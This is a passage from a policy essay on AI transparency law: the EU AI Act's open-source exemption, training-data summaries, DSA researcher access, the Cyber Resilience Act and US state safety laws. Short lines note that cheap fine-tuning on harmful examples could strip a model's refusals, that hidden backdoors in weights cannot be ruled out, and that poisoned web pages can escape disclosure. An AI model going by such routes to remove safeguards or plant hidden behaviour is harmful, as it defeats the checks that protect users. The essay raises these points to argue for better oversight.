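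The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Since August 2025 it has placed four main duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the current legal text, a provider must:

- keep documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and show it to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
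- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two obligations. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, modify and share the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines adds that the provider can't make money from access to the model. A licence that allows only research use doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires companies with very many users to ask for separate permission.

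The Act has strict rules about licences but requires developers to release relatively little. It doesn't require the training code or detailed information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition does, so an open-weight model with the right licence counts as open source under the Act.

The exemption lapses if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is:

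Training calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. This is below the 10²⁵ threshold above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Providers of systemic-risk models have to test them against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, although protection from theft has little effect when anyone can download the weights.

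Supporters of the exemption argue that published weights already provide a good deal of transparency, and that paperwork designed for large companies could stop universities and volunteers from releasing models. Regulators can also download an open model and test it without asking the developer.

But the weights don't show how the provider trained the model or what its own tests found. The exemption removes the duty to document this, although working records greatly helped the auditor in Luo and colleagues' experiment. A better rule would exempt providers only if they published the documentation. Fully open projects already publish most of it, so the change would add little work for them, while companies that release only the weights would no longer be exempt.

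A second gap concerns people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Apertus, that threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ calculations. Retraining it on 10,000 harmful examples of 500 tokens each would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁸, a millionth of the threshold, yet could remove most of the model's refusals. The threshold spares thousands of harmless projects from paperwork, but it doesn't account for how dangerous a modification is.

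The Act separately exempts complete AI systems released as open source, unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to its transparency rules for systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators. An open-source program for ranking job applicants would count as high-risk and get no exemption.

### Whether training summaries allow an audit

Open-source providers still have to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says these summaries must list large public datasets, name the provider's web crawlers, and give the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The fine for not publishing can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

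Most large companies waited until the Commission could impose those fines. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised 242 checks for grading summaries. Their search in January 2026 found only five documents to grade, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In one of the five, Microsoft answered a question about training data by stating that it follows the relevant laws.

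Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 39 published summaries and listed 20 as missing. The Dublin research group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 entries. It gives its highest grades to Pleias, Apertus and OpenLLM France, while summaries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic get between C+ and D+.

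The group also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it found none. They include four of IBM's Granite models, even though IBM leads the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The group may have missed some summaries, because companies often put them where few people would look.

The threat of fines clearly led providers to produce more documents, but the documents aren't good enough for an audit. In August the group found no provider that named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers cited Common Crawl without saying which version. Each version is a separate snapshot of the web, so outsiders couldn't look up which pages the models were trained on.

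Even a perfect summary would not let outsiders find all the harmful content in the training data. The LAION auditors found abusive images and hateful captions by examining individual entries, which a list of domains doesn't include. A company that scraped 10 million domains would have to name only the top million, so an attacker's 250 poisoned pages could be on one of the other nine million. The Commission doesn't plan to audit the underlying content, though it can act on complaints, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025).

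Training-data summaries are still useful as leads. A publisher can find out whether a company scraped its site, and when a dataset turns out to contain illegal material, as LAION-5B did, people can look up which models used it. But several of the best summaries describe models whose training data is already public, so auditors need those summaries least.

### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026. It kept the duties for general-purpose models but postponed those for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring and welfare now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

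Once the high-risk rules apply, authorities will be able to demand a system's documentation and training data. They will also be able to get its source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. A regulator could obtain the kind of records that Rotterdam leaked by accident, but journalists and campaigners will have no such right. The public will see an entry in an EU database, which, like an entry in the national algorithm registers, shows that a system exists.

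The amendments also now allow providers to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to test their systems for bias, if no other data would do and strict safeguards are in place. One safeguard is that no other party may have access to the data. This protects people's privacy, but it means that an outside auditor will probably have to rely on totals from the provider, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam.

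The European Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, as well as AI in the largest online platforms. It can inspect a company's premises and, when it finds a breach, charge the company for the cost of enforcement.

### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The companies that run them must assess the risks their services create, undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

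Researchers can ask the platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. To get internal data, they must apply to be vetted by the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for X is Ireland. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and show how they will protect the data. The project must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health.

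If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers have to make their results public free of charge.

This right covers data, and the law doesn't list source code among the things researchers can demand. They could reasonably request the stored labels that Grok gave to a sample of posts, or the results of X's experiments with different ranking weights. If they requested the ranking program itself, X would probably object on trade secret grounds. The Commission has stronger powers and can order a platform to provide access to its algorithms.

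X has voluntarily published far more code than researchers could expect to obtain under the DSA, yet it was the first company fined under the Act. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined it €120 million for three breaches (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X sold blue checkmarks that misled users about whose identity it had verified, its public archive of advertisements was incomplete and hard to use, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these breaches concerned secret code. A researcher studying how the feed affects an election needs data on what people saw, which code repositories do not contain.

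In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access, and gave it six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September, the US Justice Department applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The fine has led to a plan, but it is too early to say whether researchers will get better data.

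On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, will soon be subject to independent audits and data access requirements. Researchers may then be able to study what ChatGPT showed real users, which they can't learn by testing the model themselves.

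### Vulnerability reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that contain software, including apps and downloadable programs. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do to address it.

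This duty doesn't cover most of the flaws that AI tools find, because nobody is known to be exploiting them. Most of the thousands of unpatched flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects would not count. A biased hiring model would not count either, because bias isn't a security vulnerability. Security experts had objected to an earlier draft because a government collection of unpatched flaws would be a tempting target for spies. The narrow scope makes the collection less tempting, because attackers already know about the flaws in it.

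Volunteers who write open-source software without selling it are largely exempt. The Act sets lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to software that businesses use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in projects it helps to develop, but authorities can't fine it. The article that sets out these duties, like most of the Act, applies from 11 December 2027.

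This division is sensible because a fine would not give an overworked maintainer more time. Another rule that starts on the same date may help maintainers more. It will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. At present, a company can fix its own copy without telling the maintainer, leaving other users exposed.

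### American laws on safety disclosures

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but three states have passed laws for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

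New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

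A published framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but they can't see most of that conduct. California keeps individual incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised summaries. Illinois's auditors should be able to check more, though nobody can judge the quality of their work before 2028. These laws also barely address everyday harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a hiring model that discriminated against women would be unlikely to appear in the frameworks, incident reports or audits.

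Federal policy has concentrated on whether to restrict open weights. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, reported in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, compare it with set thresholds, and be ready to act. That was reasonable advice in 2024, when open models were much less capable of hacking. Recent tests of Kimi K3 are the kind of evidence the agency recommended collecting, but the government still needs to decide which result would justify a restriction.

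Congress is now more worried about where open models come from. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees criticised American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, for adopting Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. They warn that removing the models later would take years.

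The chairs are right to worry about hidden behaviour, since no known scan can guarantee that a model's weights contain no backdoor. But a model labelled American could contain one too, and a company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to China. A general ban would also remove useful tools, such as the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. Limits on the most sensitive uses are easier to defend.

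### Public openness or confidential audits

These laws mostly send detailed evidence to officials or approved experts and give the public a summary.

| Law | What anyone can see | What only officials or approved people can see |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Training summary | Technical documentation, and access to the model if the Commission orders it |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Database entry | Documentation, training data and, as a last resort, source code |
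| Digital Services Act | Advertising archive and edited audit reports | Internal data and explanations of algorithms |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Details of fixed vulnerabilities, from December 2027 | Early reports of attacks |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Safety frameworks | Incident reports and, in Illinois, the evidence auditors examine |

The best argument for confidential access is that it can let auditors see evidence nobody should publish. An auditor checking whether a welfare model is biased needs applicants' records, and one checking whether a service runs the model its operator describes needs to see the live servers. Publishing the weights provides neither, and if the model is good at hacking, publication also gives attackers a tool that no one can take back.

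The best argument for publication is that nobody can choose who examines the published material. Under the DSA, platforms select and pay their own auditors, which gives them a reason to avoid difficult ones. Even an honest auditor examines only some questions, and outsiders can't check the answers without seeing the evidence. Officials may also withhold what they learn. The public learned of CNAF's internal study on foreign couples only because campaigners happened to have a copy.

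Confidential access and publication can work together, as they did with New York's DNA software. One expert with confidential access found a hidden function in the code, and publishing the code let others measure the function's effect.

Public agencies that use risk scores should normally publish the code and error rates, but let only auditors see applicants' records. For a model that could help people break into networks, it is better to start by giving auditors confidential access. The public should trust this arrangement only if someone other than the developer chooses the auditors, and if the auditors can publish their findings after a fixed time, as security researchers do. Current laws do more to get evidence to officials than to ensure that auditors are chosen independently or can publish what they find.
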